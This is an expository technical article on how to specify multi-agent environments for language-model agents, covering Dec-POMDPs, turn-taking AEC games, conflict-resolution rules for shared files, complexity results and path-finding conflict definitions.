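# What must be specified when several agents share an environment, and what coordination costs in reliability

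## From one agent to several

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model that dates from the 1960s, describes a single agent acting in an environment it cannot fully see. Engineers have used it for robot navigation and machine maintenance, and researchers now use it to describe language models that work with tools. But many current systems run several language-model agents at once on the same files, databases or servers, and a description of such a system must answer questions that don't arise with a single agent. The people who build and study these systems disagree about whether existing multi-agent models already answer those questions and about how the agents should coordinate. Some doubt that using several agents is worthwhile.

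### The single-agent model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six things:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A, the set of actions the agent can take.
- T, the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.
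- O, the set of observations the agent can receive.
- Z, the observation function. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

Papers differ on the letters; Kaelbling and colleagues write Ω for the set of observations and O for the observation function. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates T with a smart home. The command to turn off the lights works with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 a network delay or a system error leaves them on. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ.

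A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. If the agent could see the state, a rule from states to actions would be enough. But it sees only observations, and different states can produce the same observation. For example, two corridors in an office building can look alike to a robot, and a policy that used only the latest observation would make the robot do the same thing in both. So the policy takes in the whole history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), and returns a probability for each action, π(a | hₜ).

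Histories get long, and theorists often compress them into a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything the agent has done and seen. The update from an old belief b to a new belief b′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. The action "east" moves it one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west with probability 0.1, and a wall at either end keeps it where it is. After one move east, the transition function T alone gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four squares. Because the agent has not seen the goal, the third probability drops to zero and the others scale up to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east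 again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in the last square rises to 0.736. If the agent computes these beliefs correctly, no other information about its past would help it act better.

That update uses only things the agent has, namely its own action, its own observation, and a model of how the world responds. This works because no other agent is acting. The timing depends on the same assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the agent and world as interacting "synchronously", which means that the world changes only when the agent acts, so the agent loses nothing by deliberating for a minute.

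### A language model as the agent

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the environments in which researchers train and test language-model agents. It treats the environment as a POMDP and the model as the policy. An action is a stretch of text that can include replies to the user and tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or query a database. The observation is what the tool returns.

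*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to use tools, describes the state in more detail. It splits the state into an environment part, which holds databases, workspace files and executable tools, and an interaction part, which holds the task instructions, the observations so far and the model's reasoning. A tool call may change the environment part, and every action and observation lengthens the interaction part. When the episode ends, a checking program inspects both parts and returns a reward of 1 or 0.

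The history's concrete counterpart here is the context, the text the model receives before it produces its next action. In the simplest case, the context is the full history, including every tool call and result. Often, though, the harness, the software that builds the context and executes the tool calls, leaves some of the history out. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a paper on how agents recover from failures, has the agent act on m = f(h), where f may truncate the history h, summarise it, or retrieve pieces of it from a memory store. The policy is then π(a | f(h)), so two agents with the same model and the same history can behave differently if their harnesses apply a different f.

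Li, He and colleagues tested how much this matters with one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept the tasks fixed and roughly doubled the amount of data in the environment three times. When the harness appended every raw tool result to the context, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 0.95 to 0.42. When the model instead wrote programs that called the tools, kept the results in variables and printed only selected output, the share stayed above 0.90. The second figure probably makes the programmatic harness look better than it is, since the team had kept only tasks that this same model sometimes solved under that harness at every size. The large fall under the first harness doesn't depend on that choice in the same way. Whoever writes the harness therefore partly decides what an agent effectively observes.

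That raises the question of where the agent ends and the environment begins. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) defines the policy as the model plus its scaffold (the prompting, memory management and tool routing) and places the tools in the environment. Under this definition, a harness belongs partly to each, since building the context is part of the policy and executing a tool call is part of the transition function. The distinction hardly matters with one agent, but it matters with two because they may have separate contexts and still depend on the same software to decide whose call takes effect.

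### Adding a second agent

When a second agent starts work in the same environment, the first change to the notation is to add an agent index, a subscript that gives each agent its own action set and observation set.

| | One agent | Two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | A | A₁, A₂ |
| Observations | O | O₁, O₂ |
| History | h | h₁, h₂ |
| Policy | π(a \| h) | π₁(a₁ \| h₁), π₂(a₂ \| h₂) |

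A joint action is a list with one action from each agent, (a₁, a₂), and a joint observation is the corresponding list (o₁, o₂). Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, use this notation for teams of language models, as part of a Dec-POMDP, the standard extension of the POMDP to several agents with a common reward. Each of their agents has its own context and acts on its own history. The probability of a joint action is therefore a product:

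π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂)

The product means that the agents choose independently once the two histories are fixed. Any coordination between their actions must therefore come from the policies they started with or from something already in their histories, such as a message or a change that one of them noticed in a file.

Writing A₁, A₂, O₁ and O₂ is easy but specifies very little about the environment. If each agent has ten actions, two agents have a hundred joint actions and three have a thousand. The single-agent transition function covers only the original ten, so someone has to specify what happens when two actions are taken together. In what follows, "adding an agent index" means adding only the subscripts.

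The belief update also becomes harder, because the next state now depends on both a₁ and a₂, and agent 1 may never learn what a₂ was. To compute the sum over states, agent 1 has to guess the other agent's action, and therefore also its policy and what it has seen, none of which is part of the single-agent model.

### Two agents and a counter

A small example shows the difficulties. A file named counter.txt holds the number 0. Two language-model agents have access to it, and a user tells each of them to add one to the number. The user wants the file to hold 2 when both have finished.

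Each agent has two tools. "Read" returns the number in the file, and "Write(n)" replaces whatever is in the file with n. Neither tool adds one in a single step, so an agent has to read the number, add one, and write the result. The agents cannot send each other messages, and neither instruction mentions the other agent.

In the notation, the state contains the number in the file and both agents' contexts. The action sets A₁ and A₂ each consist of read, write(n) for every n, and stop. The observations are the numbers that read returns and the confirmations that write returns. The reward is 1 if the file holds 2 once both agents have stopped, and 0 otherwise.

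A single agent instructed to add one can simply read 0, write 1 and stop. It can take any amount of time between the read and the write, because only its own write can change the file. A second agent could change the file during that time. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling agents that run at the same time, points out that a value stays unchanged in an agent's context after it is read, and that the agent treats it as current until it reads again or the system notifies it of a change.

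This small example shows a common pattern. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that read the same version of a shared source file, change different functions in it, and write the file back. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents software for coordinating such agents, starts from the same sequence of two reads followed by two writes. The pattern can now arise in commercial products too. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents teams of coding agents with a shared task list and a messaging channel. Anthropic labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default.

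### What the index leaves open

Before anyone can say what the two agents will do to the counter, they need answers to four questions.

1. How do actions combine? Suppose agent 1 reads and agent 2 writes 1 in the same step. Agent 1 could receive the old number or the new one, and the descriptions of read and write as separate actions don't settle which. The question arises even where nobody is in anyone's way. Two robots may be able to lift a table that neither can lift alone, and no amount of data on solo lifting will show it.

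2. Who acts when? The survey by Li and colleagues has the agents act "simultaneously". Language-model agents rarely do. According to Yang and colleagues, a model reasons for seconds to minutes while a tool call finishes in milliseconds, so one agent may complete several calls during a single thought of the other. A rule that decides whose turn comes next, and when an action takes effect, is a scheduler. The agent index does not include one.

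3. Who sees what? Each agent in the counter example has a private context, and tool calls are its only view of the file. Agent 2 will not learn of agent 1's write unless it reads afterwards or the harness notifies it. One would also want to know from what moment a write becomes visible, and whether an agent can see that the other has read the file and is about to write. A statement that covers all this is a visibility relation.

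4. What happens in a conflict? One file cannot hold two different contents, and one square on a game board may have room for a single piece. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, a software library for training several agents together, note that the environment has to resolve such cases somehow, and that programmers easily do so by accident, through the order in which the code happens to loop over the agents. The rule, deliberate or not, is the conflict semantics.

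The questions overlap, since a scheduler that lets only one agent act at a time also prevents two writes in the same step. But answering one question doesn't answer the rest, because even with strict turns, an agent can act on a number it read three turns ago.

They also rely on a distinction between reads and writes that the POMDP does not make. Kaelbling and colleagues treat actions that gather information and actions that change the world as one kind of thing, because nearly every action does some of both. Yang and colleagues separate reads, which leave the shared environment unchanged, from writes, which modify it. For a single agent, Kaelbling and colleagues' treatment is more general and loses nothing. When two agents use the same file, two reads are harmless, but a read followed by the other agent's write may not be, so reasoning about interference requires the distinction.

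Current systems mostly avoid these questions. Lyu and colleagues find three approaches: running one agent at a time, giving each agent its own set of files to write, or giving each agent a copy of everything and merging the copies at the end. The second approach doesn't help with the counter, because both agents have to write to the same file.

Researchers and engineers who address these questions fall roughly into five camps. Some hold that a joint model is enough, because transition and observation functions that cover every joint action already contain all four answers. Others, including Yang and colleagues, reply that designers in practice leave the rules for simultaneous access "underspecified", and that these rules must be stated explicitly. A third group wants agents to coordinate by messages, and Lin and colleagues make broadcasting a fixed step in every team agent's loop. A fourth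 wants agents to coordinate through the environment, by the changes they make and find there. A fifth would give the work to a single agent, which in the counter example would be told to add two.

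## The view that a joint model already covers everything

Defenders of the existing models answer the four questions by saying that the models contain more than an agent index. The models also contain functions that take the actions of all agents at once and must return a value for every combination of actions.

### The Dec-POMDP and its relatives

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues defined the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). It keeps the POMDP's set of states S, one of which is the starting state, and gives each of n agents its own action set Aᵢ and observation set Oᵢ. The other parts are:

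- T, the transition function. T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the probability of the next state given what every agent does.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) is a single number that the whole team receives.
- Z, the observation function. Z(o₁, …, oₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) is the probability that agent 1 receives o₁, agent 2 receives o₂, and so on.
- H, the horizon, which is the number of steps.

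A joint policy is a list of local policies, one per agent, each of which selects actions based only on that agent's own history. The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. If there is only one agent, the model reduces to a POMDP. When there are several, they are separate only in what each knows when it chooses an action. The transition function T, reward function R and observation function Z are defined jointly for all agents, so a list of agents does not specify them.

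A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) has the same parts as a Dec-POMDP, except that each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ, which changes what counts as a solution. In a Dec-POMDP, some joint policy is always best for everyone, because all the agents maximize the same reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this as their reason for preferring the Dec-POMDP for cooperative teams. In a POSG, each agent can only do as well as possible given the others' policies. Several joint policies may meet that condition, and some may be worse for every agent than others.

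Other models differ in what the agents share. Boutilier introduced the multi-agent Markov decision process (MDP) in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) as a cooperative game in which all agents have the same utility function and see the full state. In a multi-agent partially observable MDP (MPOMDP), no agent sees the state, but the agents pool their partial observations at every step. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, assume that agents can do this without noise, delay or a penalty for communicating.

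| Model | What each agent knows | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent MDP | The state | Shared |
| MPOMDP | Everyone's observations | Shared |
| Dec-MDP | Its own observations; all agents' observations together would reveal the state | Shared |
| Dec-POMDP | Its own observations | Shared |
| Stochastic game | The state | One per agent |
| POSG | Its own observations | One per agent |

The POSG is the most general model in the table, and a modeller can get any of the others by restricting it.

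In the multi-agent MDP and the MPOMDP, all agents have the same information, so one central controller could choose every action. Amato and Oliehoek point out that an MPOMDP is therefore just a POMDP whose action and observation sets grow exponentially with the number of agents. Many tasks have structure that lets the modeller avoid writing down T for every joint action. In one of Amato and Oliehoek's examples, agents fight fires at several houses, and the reward depends only on how much water reaches each house, so the modeller can describe each house and the few agents near it separately.

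### Fitting the four questions into the functions

The counter illustrates the argument for completeness. Suppose the file holds 0 and, in the same step, agent 1 writes 1 and agent 2 reads. T sets the file to 1. Z then gives agent 2 the old number, the new number, or each with probability one half if the harness is unpredictable. Bernstein and colleagues let Z depend on both the old state and the new one, so all three are possible. Some definitions let an agent's observation depend only on the new state and its own action, but a modeller using one of them can add the previous number to the state. Most of the argument relies on adding to the state whatever a rule needs to refer to.

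Turn order can also be included in the state. Let the state consist of the number in the file and the agent whose turn it is. On agent 1's turn, T applies a₁, ignores a₂, and then updates whose turn it is. The turn can rotate, pass at random, or depend on what just happened. The state can also account for slow agents. If one step stands for a second and agent 2 needs 40 seconds to think, the state includes a countdown from 40, and T ignores agent 2 until the countdown reaches zero. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) uses an existing model of this kind, the macro-action Dec-POMDP, in which each agent picks an option that lasts several steps and picks again when that option ends, while its teammates continue with theirs.

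A message is an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver. The modeller adds send(m) to A₁ and defines Z so that agent 2 receives m in the next step, ten steps later, or with probability 0.9. Chen and colleagues treat communication this way, as part of each agent's action. Z also determines everything else each agent sees, including whether the harness notifies agent 2 when the file changes.

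T includes the rules for resolving conflicts. If both agents write in the same step, T can keep agent 1's number, keep one of the two at random, or leave the file unchanged while Z returns an error to both. A lock is an entry in the state that records which agent may write. The model can also represent a team whose membership changes, as long as the team has a maximum size, because the state can mark some agents as inactive, although Terry and colleagues call this case "very awkward" for software built on the POSG in their paper on PettingZoo.

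### Simultaneous moves and turns are interchangeable

*Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves the claim about turn order. It defines a model in which only one agent acts at a time and shows that this model can describe exactly the same situations as the POSG.

An Agent Environment Cycle (AEC) game has N agents and an extra player, number 0, that stands for the environment. Its distinctive parts are:

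- Tᵢ(s, aᵢ), the state that results when agent i takes action aᵢ. This involves no chance.
- P(s, s′), the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when the environment takes its turn.
- ν(s, i, a, j), the probability that j acts next after i has taken action a in state s.

Each agent also has an observation function, which depends on the current state, and a reward function, which can give it a reward after any agent's turn. The next-agent function ν determines which agent acts next. Terry and colleagues illustrate it with the card game Uno, in which a card can reverse the order of play or skip the next player.

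A model with strict turns can describe simultaneous action, though this isn't obvious. The proof builds an AEC game from an arbitrary POSG as follows.

1. The new state is (s, a₁, …, a_N), which is the old state plus one slot per agent.
2. On its turn, agent i puts its chosen action into slot i. Nothing else changes.
3. ν passes the turn from agent 1 to agent 2 and so on up to agent N, then to the environment, then back to agent 1.
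4. On its turn, the environment takes the N actions in the slots and draws the next state from the POSG's own transition function. It also pays all the rewards. The earlier turns pay nothing.
5. Observations depend on s and ignore the slots.

The last point keeps the moves effectively simultaneous. Agent 2 chooses after agent 1 but learns nothing about agent 1's choice. Terry and colleagues compare this to a game in which players take turns laying a card face down, then turn all the cards over together.

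The rest follows by induction. Suppose that after t steps of the POSG and t(N+1) steps of the AEC game, every state s has the same probability in both. The next N steps of the AEC game only fill slots and leave s unchanged. The environment's step then applies the same transition function to the same joint action, so the probabilities still agree after t+1 steps of the POSG and (t+1)(N+1) steps of the AEC game. With the counter and two agents, one POSG step becomes three AEC steps. The first agent's step changes the state from (0, –, –) to (0, write 1, –), the second agent's step changes it to (0, write 1, read), and the environment's step sets the number to 1.

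Conversely, every AEC game has an equivalent POSG. The proof stores the current player in the state, as the turn-taking counter above does. All agents submit an action at every step, but the transition function uses only the action of the agent whose turn it is. If the AEC game has random rewards, the state also records the rewards drawn. The construction keeps the observation functions unchanged, but every agent in a POSG receives an observation at every step, while in an AEC game only the agent about to act receives one. An agent that remembers its observations could therefore learn more in the converted game. The modeller can prevent this by giving waiting agents a blank observation, since the state already records whose turn it is.

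Terry and colleagues developed the AEC game because assuming that agents act simultaneously had caused bugs in widely used software. But they also proved that a POSG can express any turn order an AEC game can, which supports the defenders of the joint model.

### What separate information does to the difficulty

A problem can be completely described and still be very hard to solve. Bernstein and colleagues measured the difficulty of deciding whether, given a model, a horizon and a target, there is a policy whose expected total reward reaches the target. That difficulty depends on what each agent knows.

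| Model | Complexity with a finite horizon |
| --- | --- |
| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the problem's size. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those whose guessed solutions it can check in exponential time. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. The results in the table assume a horizon shorter than the number of states.

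Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so a fast method for POMDPs remains conceivable, though few expect one. A fast method for Dec-POMDPs is ruled out, because P and NEXP are known to differ. In an earlier version of the paper (2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman add that exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case, while methods for Dec-POMDPs most likely need doubly exponential time. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can find the optimum in general, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that gets within any chosen distance of it.

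The number of policies gives a first idea of how hard the problem is. Suppose an agent has two actions, receives one of two observations after each step, and acts five times. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 observation histories, so it has 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² joint policies. For a single agent in a POMDP, though, theorists don't have to compare all two billion policies, because the belief state lets them work out the best action for each belief separately, starting from the last step and going backwards.

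That shortcut fails with two agents, for example in this simplified version of the game that Bernstein and colleagues use in their proof. The game has a row of three squares and two kinds of tile, 0 and 1. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent then names a tile for its square. If the two squares are next to each other, the left one must get tile 0 and the right one tile 1, or the team loses a point.

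A controller that sees both squares never loses. It answers 0 and 1 both for the first and second squares and for the second and third. The middle square therefore gets tile 1 in one case and tile 0 in the other, which is allowed. But an agent that sees only the middle square should answer 1 if its partner has the first square and 0 if its partner has the third, and it can't tell which square its partner has. So no pair of local policies avoids every loss.

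In the full proof, the board has n rows and n columns, with a list of which tiles may be neighbours. The environment gives each agent a position, bit by bit, and each agent names a tile for it. The environment penalizes the team if the named tiles break a neighbour rule, if the upper-left square gets the wrong tile, or if both agents hold the same square and name different tiles. The agents can avoid every penalty only if both have memorized the same correct tiling of the whole board. With ten bits per coordinate, the game takes about 40 steps, but the board has more than a million squares. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is known to be NEXP-complete, so deciding whether the team can avoid every penalty is at least as hard.

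An agent's belief about the state does not summarize what the other agents will do. The robot in the corridor could forget its past once it had computed its belief. But an agent in the tile game can know the exact probability of each square its partner might hold and still not know which tile to name, because the best choice depends on the tile its partner would name for each square. The partner's best choices also depend on the first agent's policy, so someone has to choose the two complete policies together.

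The difficulty lies in finding the joint policy. It disappears if the partner's policy is fixed, because agent 1 then faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the partner's history. Checking a given joint policy is also comparatively easy. Bernstein and colleagues do it by treating the whole team as one POMDP agent with a fixed policy.

This difficulty doesn't make the model incomplete. It comes from the tile game itself, so any accurate description of the game would have it too. But it means a designer who has specified a Dec-POMDP usually can't compute the best joint policy unless the problem is small or has special structure.

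### Training teams of language models

Since 2025, several groups have used the Dec-POMDP to define what the agents see, do and get rewarded for, and then trained the agents by trial and error without claiming to find the optimum. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a paper about factories, describes this as a newer line of work that treats a team of language models as the decentralized policies of a cooperative game.

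Liu and colleagues wrote an early version in which an observation is a prompt, an action is a complete response, and the state includes both the external systems the agents work with and a part of the user's situation that nobody can access. In their experiments, two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, write a Python function together. One copy, the helper, writes an auxiliary function, and the other, the main agent, writes the function that should call it. In the basic setup, neither sees what the other writes.

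All four questions have answers in this setup. The harness joins the two pieces of code into one program. Both agents respond once per turn, at the same time, and each sees only its own prompt. If the pieces don't fit together, the joined program fails and the team's reward is low. The reward has levels for the right structure, valid syntax, passed tests and actual use of the helper's function, and a higher level counts only if the team has met the lower ones.

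During training, the two agents produce a group of joint responses to the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each joint response's reward and uses the difference to update both agents. An agent's response therefore becomes more likely if the joint response it was part of scored above average, even if the other agent deserved the credit.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, for the standard HumanEval problems and for a set that Liu and colleagues chose because the work is easy to divide.

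| Setup | HumanEval | Divisible problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, untrained | 38.7 | 50.0 |
| One agent, trained | 45.1 | 62.5 |
| Two agents, untrained, no communication | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two agents, untrained, main agent sees helper's code | 53.4 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, trained together, no communication | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Two agents, trained together, feedback from a larger model | 67.9 | 73.2 |

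Joint training clearly helped the two agents that couldn't communicate, but it is less clear whether it made them better than one agent. With three attempts allowed, the trained single agent solved 64.5% of the HumanEval problems, while the trained pair without feedback solved 55.6%. Going by the stated split, the HumanEval test set probably had only about 40 problems. The last row also isn't a fair comparison with the others, because Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, reviewed the code between turns.

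Chen and colleagues extended the approach to longer tasks with tools. In one task, an explorer can only read a file system and an editor can only change it. The editor may move or delete a file only if the explorer found its path in an earlier turn. Their environment therefore contains an explicit rule about who can use which information and from when, and the Dec-POMDP could represent that rule.

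Their method also addresses the difficulty that the tile game illustrates. They gave each agent an extra component that learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action. On a task in which one agent inspects a simulated phone and the other operates it, teams without this component succeeded 59.2% of the time. Training it only to predict the partner's action raised that to 64.5%, and training it on both predictions raised it to 77.5%. There were 15 test tasks and the results varied considerably between runs, so the smaller gain could be noise. The larger gain is more convincing, especially since the full method also had the highest average on their five other tasks.

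Other papers vary parts of the model. *LangMARL* (2026) keeps the shared reward but uses natural language to assign credit for it to individual agents. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) treats the reward as hidden and takes the training signal from preferences. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the Dec-POMDP to study agents that must cooperate without having practised together. The model is regularly used for language-model teams, though often for tasks designed with simple interaction between agents.

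### A complete model can still be wrong

The main objection to this view is that the theorems, though correct, don't guarantee that the modeller has written the right transition function. They establish only that, for any given rule, some transition function captures it.

Suppose a modeller specifies that when both agents write 1 to a file holding 0 in the same step, the file ends up holding 2. This is a valid Dec-POMDP, and a planner would correctly conclude from it that both agents should write 1 at once. The real file would then hold 1. The modeller may have assumed that two successful increments add up to 2 without ever considering simultaneous writes.

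Papers on language-model teams also tend to introduce T as a symbol and let the harness determine its content. Liu and colleagues define it as a distribution over next states that reflects changes in the user's situation and in external systems. That's enough for training, because the agents learn from whatever the software does. But a reader couldn't tell from the definition alone what would happen if two agents edited the same file.

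Defenders reply that this is a modelling error rather than a gap in the model. If a model of the smart home assumes that the lights always turn off, when the command actually fails one time in ten, its transition function is also wrong, but nobody concludes that POMDPs are incomplete. Even Terry and colleagues, who argue against basing software on the POSG, describe it and the AEC game as equally powerful mathematically. They object that the POSG is "conceptually ill suited" to programs that update one agent at a time.

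The reply seems mathematically right, but it's less reassuring as practical advice, because mistakes about joint actions are harder to notice than the mistake about the lights. Anyone who watches the smart home for a day will see the command fail. A wrong entry for two simultaneous writes, however, has no effect until two agents write at the same moment, and a team can run many times before that happens. We can't tell from the equivalence theorems whether designers would make fewer such mistakes if they had to state the scheduler, the visibility relation and the conflict semantics separately, because that depends on how people build software.

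## The case for stating how conflicts are resolved

Some researchers accept that a transition function can express any rule but still want designers to state the rules of execution explicitly: who acts when, who sees what, and what happens in a conflict. The reason is easiest to see with conflicts, since two designers who agree on every state and action can still build systems that end up in different states if they resolve conflicts differently.

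### Four ways to run the counter

A file holds 0, and two agents each have to add one to it. If agent 1 finishes before agent 2 starts, agent 2 reads 1 and writes 2, as the user wanted.

Now suppose the calls arrive in a different order. Agent 1 reads 0, agent 2 reads 0, agent 1 writes 1, and agent 2 writes 1. Let x be the number in the file, n the number an agent asks to write, and r the number that agent last read. Since r is in the agent's context, it is already part of the state. The harness could follow any of these rules:

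- Last write wins: x′ = n. The file ends at 1, and one of the two increments is lost.
- Version check: x′ = n if r = x. Otherwise the file stays as it is and the agent gets an error. Agent 2's write fails, because r is 0 and x is 1. If agent 2 tries again, it reads 1 and writes 2.
- Merge: x′ = x + (n − r). The harness treats agent 2's write as "add one", so the file ends at 1 + (1 − 0) = 2.

The states and the two action sets are the same in every case, and only the transition function and the second rule's error message differ. Real systems usually compare version numbers that go up with every write, because comparing contents would miss a value that another agent changed and then changed back. The version number adds one entry to the state.

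Database researchers call a concurrent run serializable if it gives the same result as some run in which the participants act one after another. For a run of agents, Lyu and colleagues require that each agent has read what it would have read at its place in the serial order, and that every object ends in the state that order would have left. The run that ends at 1 fails because both serial orders give 2, while the run with the retry passes. Merging leaves the correct value in the file but fails the requirement on reads, because agent 2 never reads the 1 and could well report to its user that the counter now stands at 1.

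### Actions that contradict each other

The idea of writing conflicts into action descriptions is older than language-model agents. In *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, Boutilier and Brafman (2001) extended STRIPS, a planning language that describes an action by its preconditions and effects. They added a list of the actions that must, or must not, happen at the same time for the effects to occur. For example, an agent can pick up a block only if no other agent tries to pick up the same block in that step. If an agent lowers one side of a table, everything on it slides off unless another agent lowers the other side at the same time.

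In this language an individual action doesn't change the state on its own. Joint actions do, and a joint action is consistent if it meets three conditions:

1. The preconditions of the individual actions don't contradict each other.
2. Their effects don't contradict each other.
3. Every action's list of required and forbidden companions is satisfied.

The next state then follows from applying all the effects together. If one action makes a statement true and another makes it false, the joint action is inconsistent, and the modeller has to either state what happens or forbid the combination. Boutilier and Brafman considered having a program find and forbid such pairs. They point out that this is valid only if the two actions can't meaningfully happen together. If they can, someone has to find out their combined effect.

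The counter shows a limit of this check, which finds only contradictory effects. Simultaneous writes of 1 and 5 contradict each other, so the modeller has to deal with them. But two simultaneous writes of 1 agree, so they pass, and the file ends at 1 even though the user wanted two increments.

Boutilier and Brafman's examples also show that serializability isn't always the right goal. Two agents want to carry a table with blocks on it. If they lift their sides one after the other, the blocks fall off, so no serial order produces a good outcome and they have to lift together. In another example, a program copies variable p into q and q into p at the same time. If p is 1 and q is 2, either serial order leaves both variables equal, while a simultaneous copy swaps them. Whether the swap is correct depends on the machine. On a half-duplex communication line, which carries messages in only one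 direction at a time, the designer has to rule out simultaneous sending.

The planner depends on a central controller to choose the joint plan and on some way to synchronize the agents. Teams of language-model agents often have neither, so conflicts that the planner would have prevented can occur while they run.

### What counts as a conflict

Even the word "conflict" needs a definition, as research on multi-agent path finding shows. In this problem, each agent has a start and a goal on a graph, and at every step it either moves to a neighbouring vertex or waits. A solution must avoid collisions. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five kinds of conflict, using πᵢ[x] for the position of agent i after x steps.

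| Conflict | What the agents do | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertex | Two agents occupy the same vertex | πᵢ[x] = πⱼ[x] |
| Edge | Two agents cross the same edge in the same direction | πᵢ[x] = πⱼ[x] and πᵢ[x+1] = πⱼ[x+1] |
| Following | One agent enters a vertex that another occupied one step earlier | πᵢ[x+1] = πⱼ[x] |
| Cycle | Several agents in a ring each move to the vertex the next one is leaving | πᵢ[x+1] = πⱼ[x] all the way round the ring |
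| Swapping | Two agents trade places | πᵢ[x+1] = πⱼ[x] and πⱼ[x+1] = πᵢ[x] |

Forbidding vertex conflicts also rules out edge conflicts, and forbidding following rules out cycles and swaps. Still, Stern and colleagues conclude that anyone who defines a path-finding problem has to say which conflicts a solution may contain. Researchers differ on which conflicts to allow. Most work on search-based methods forbids swapping but allows following. Some work that translates the problem into another formal language forbids both, and some work in which agents can hand over their loads allows swapping.

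The choice of conflict rules can decide whether a problem has a solution, even when the graph, robots, actions and goals stay the same. Suppose four robots fill a two-by-two grid and each must move one square clockwise. They finish in one step if the rules allow cycles. But if the rules forbid following, which means entering a square as another robot leaves it, no robot can ever move because no square is ever empty.

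The vocabulary hasn't settled either. Stern and colleagues use "edge conflict" for two agents that cross an edge in the same direction. *Learning to Resolve Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search* (2020) uses it for agents that cross in opposite directions, and *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) uses it for both. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), on warehouse robots, keeps Stern and colleagues' five conflict types but treats a cycle as a condition for deadlock, so the rotation that solves the two-by-two puzzle becomes a hazard. Stern and colleagues wrote their paper because such assumptions were often left implicit, which made it hard to compare methods or find papers relevant to a given application. This is some evidence that unstated conflict rules cause harm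 in practice, at least to researchers.

Path planning requires only a rule for which plans to reject. A model of agents that act without a common plan must also specify what happens when two of them try to enter the same square.

### Choosing a rule

Designers have at least seven rules to choose from. The table applies each rule to the counter when both agents have read 0, or are about to read it, and would then write 1.

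| Rule | What the harness does | Final number | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority | Keeps agent 1's write and drops agent 2's | 1 | The same agent always loses |
| Random choice | Keeps one write at random | 1 | Runs are hard to reproduce |
| Block all | Refuses both writes | 0 | Agents that retry together can block each other again |
| Last write wins | Applies both writes in order | 1 | Work disappears without an error |
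| Reject and retry | Refuses the outdated write, and the agent reads again | 2 | The agent repeats work |
| Lock | Lets only one agent at a time read and write | 2 | Other agents wait |
| Merge | Combines the two changes | 2 | Many changes can't be combined |

The first four look bad here because both writes contain work the user wants, but they are sensible for other tasks. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a test environment in which agents choose tasks, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others idle for one step. The task still gets done, so priority does little harm there. A fixed priority can also arise unintentionally and skew results, for example when a simulator breaks ties by the order of its loop.

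Cardei and colleagues count conflicts separately from the idling they cause. If five agents pick the same task, that counts as one conflict and four idle agents. They found that teams with nearly identical total reward could coordinate quite differently, and that a penalty for conflicts could change the agents' behaviour with little effect on how well they did the task. So a team's reward can be a poor guide to how often its agents conflict.

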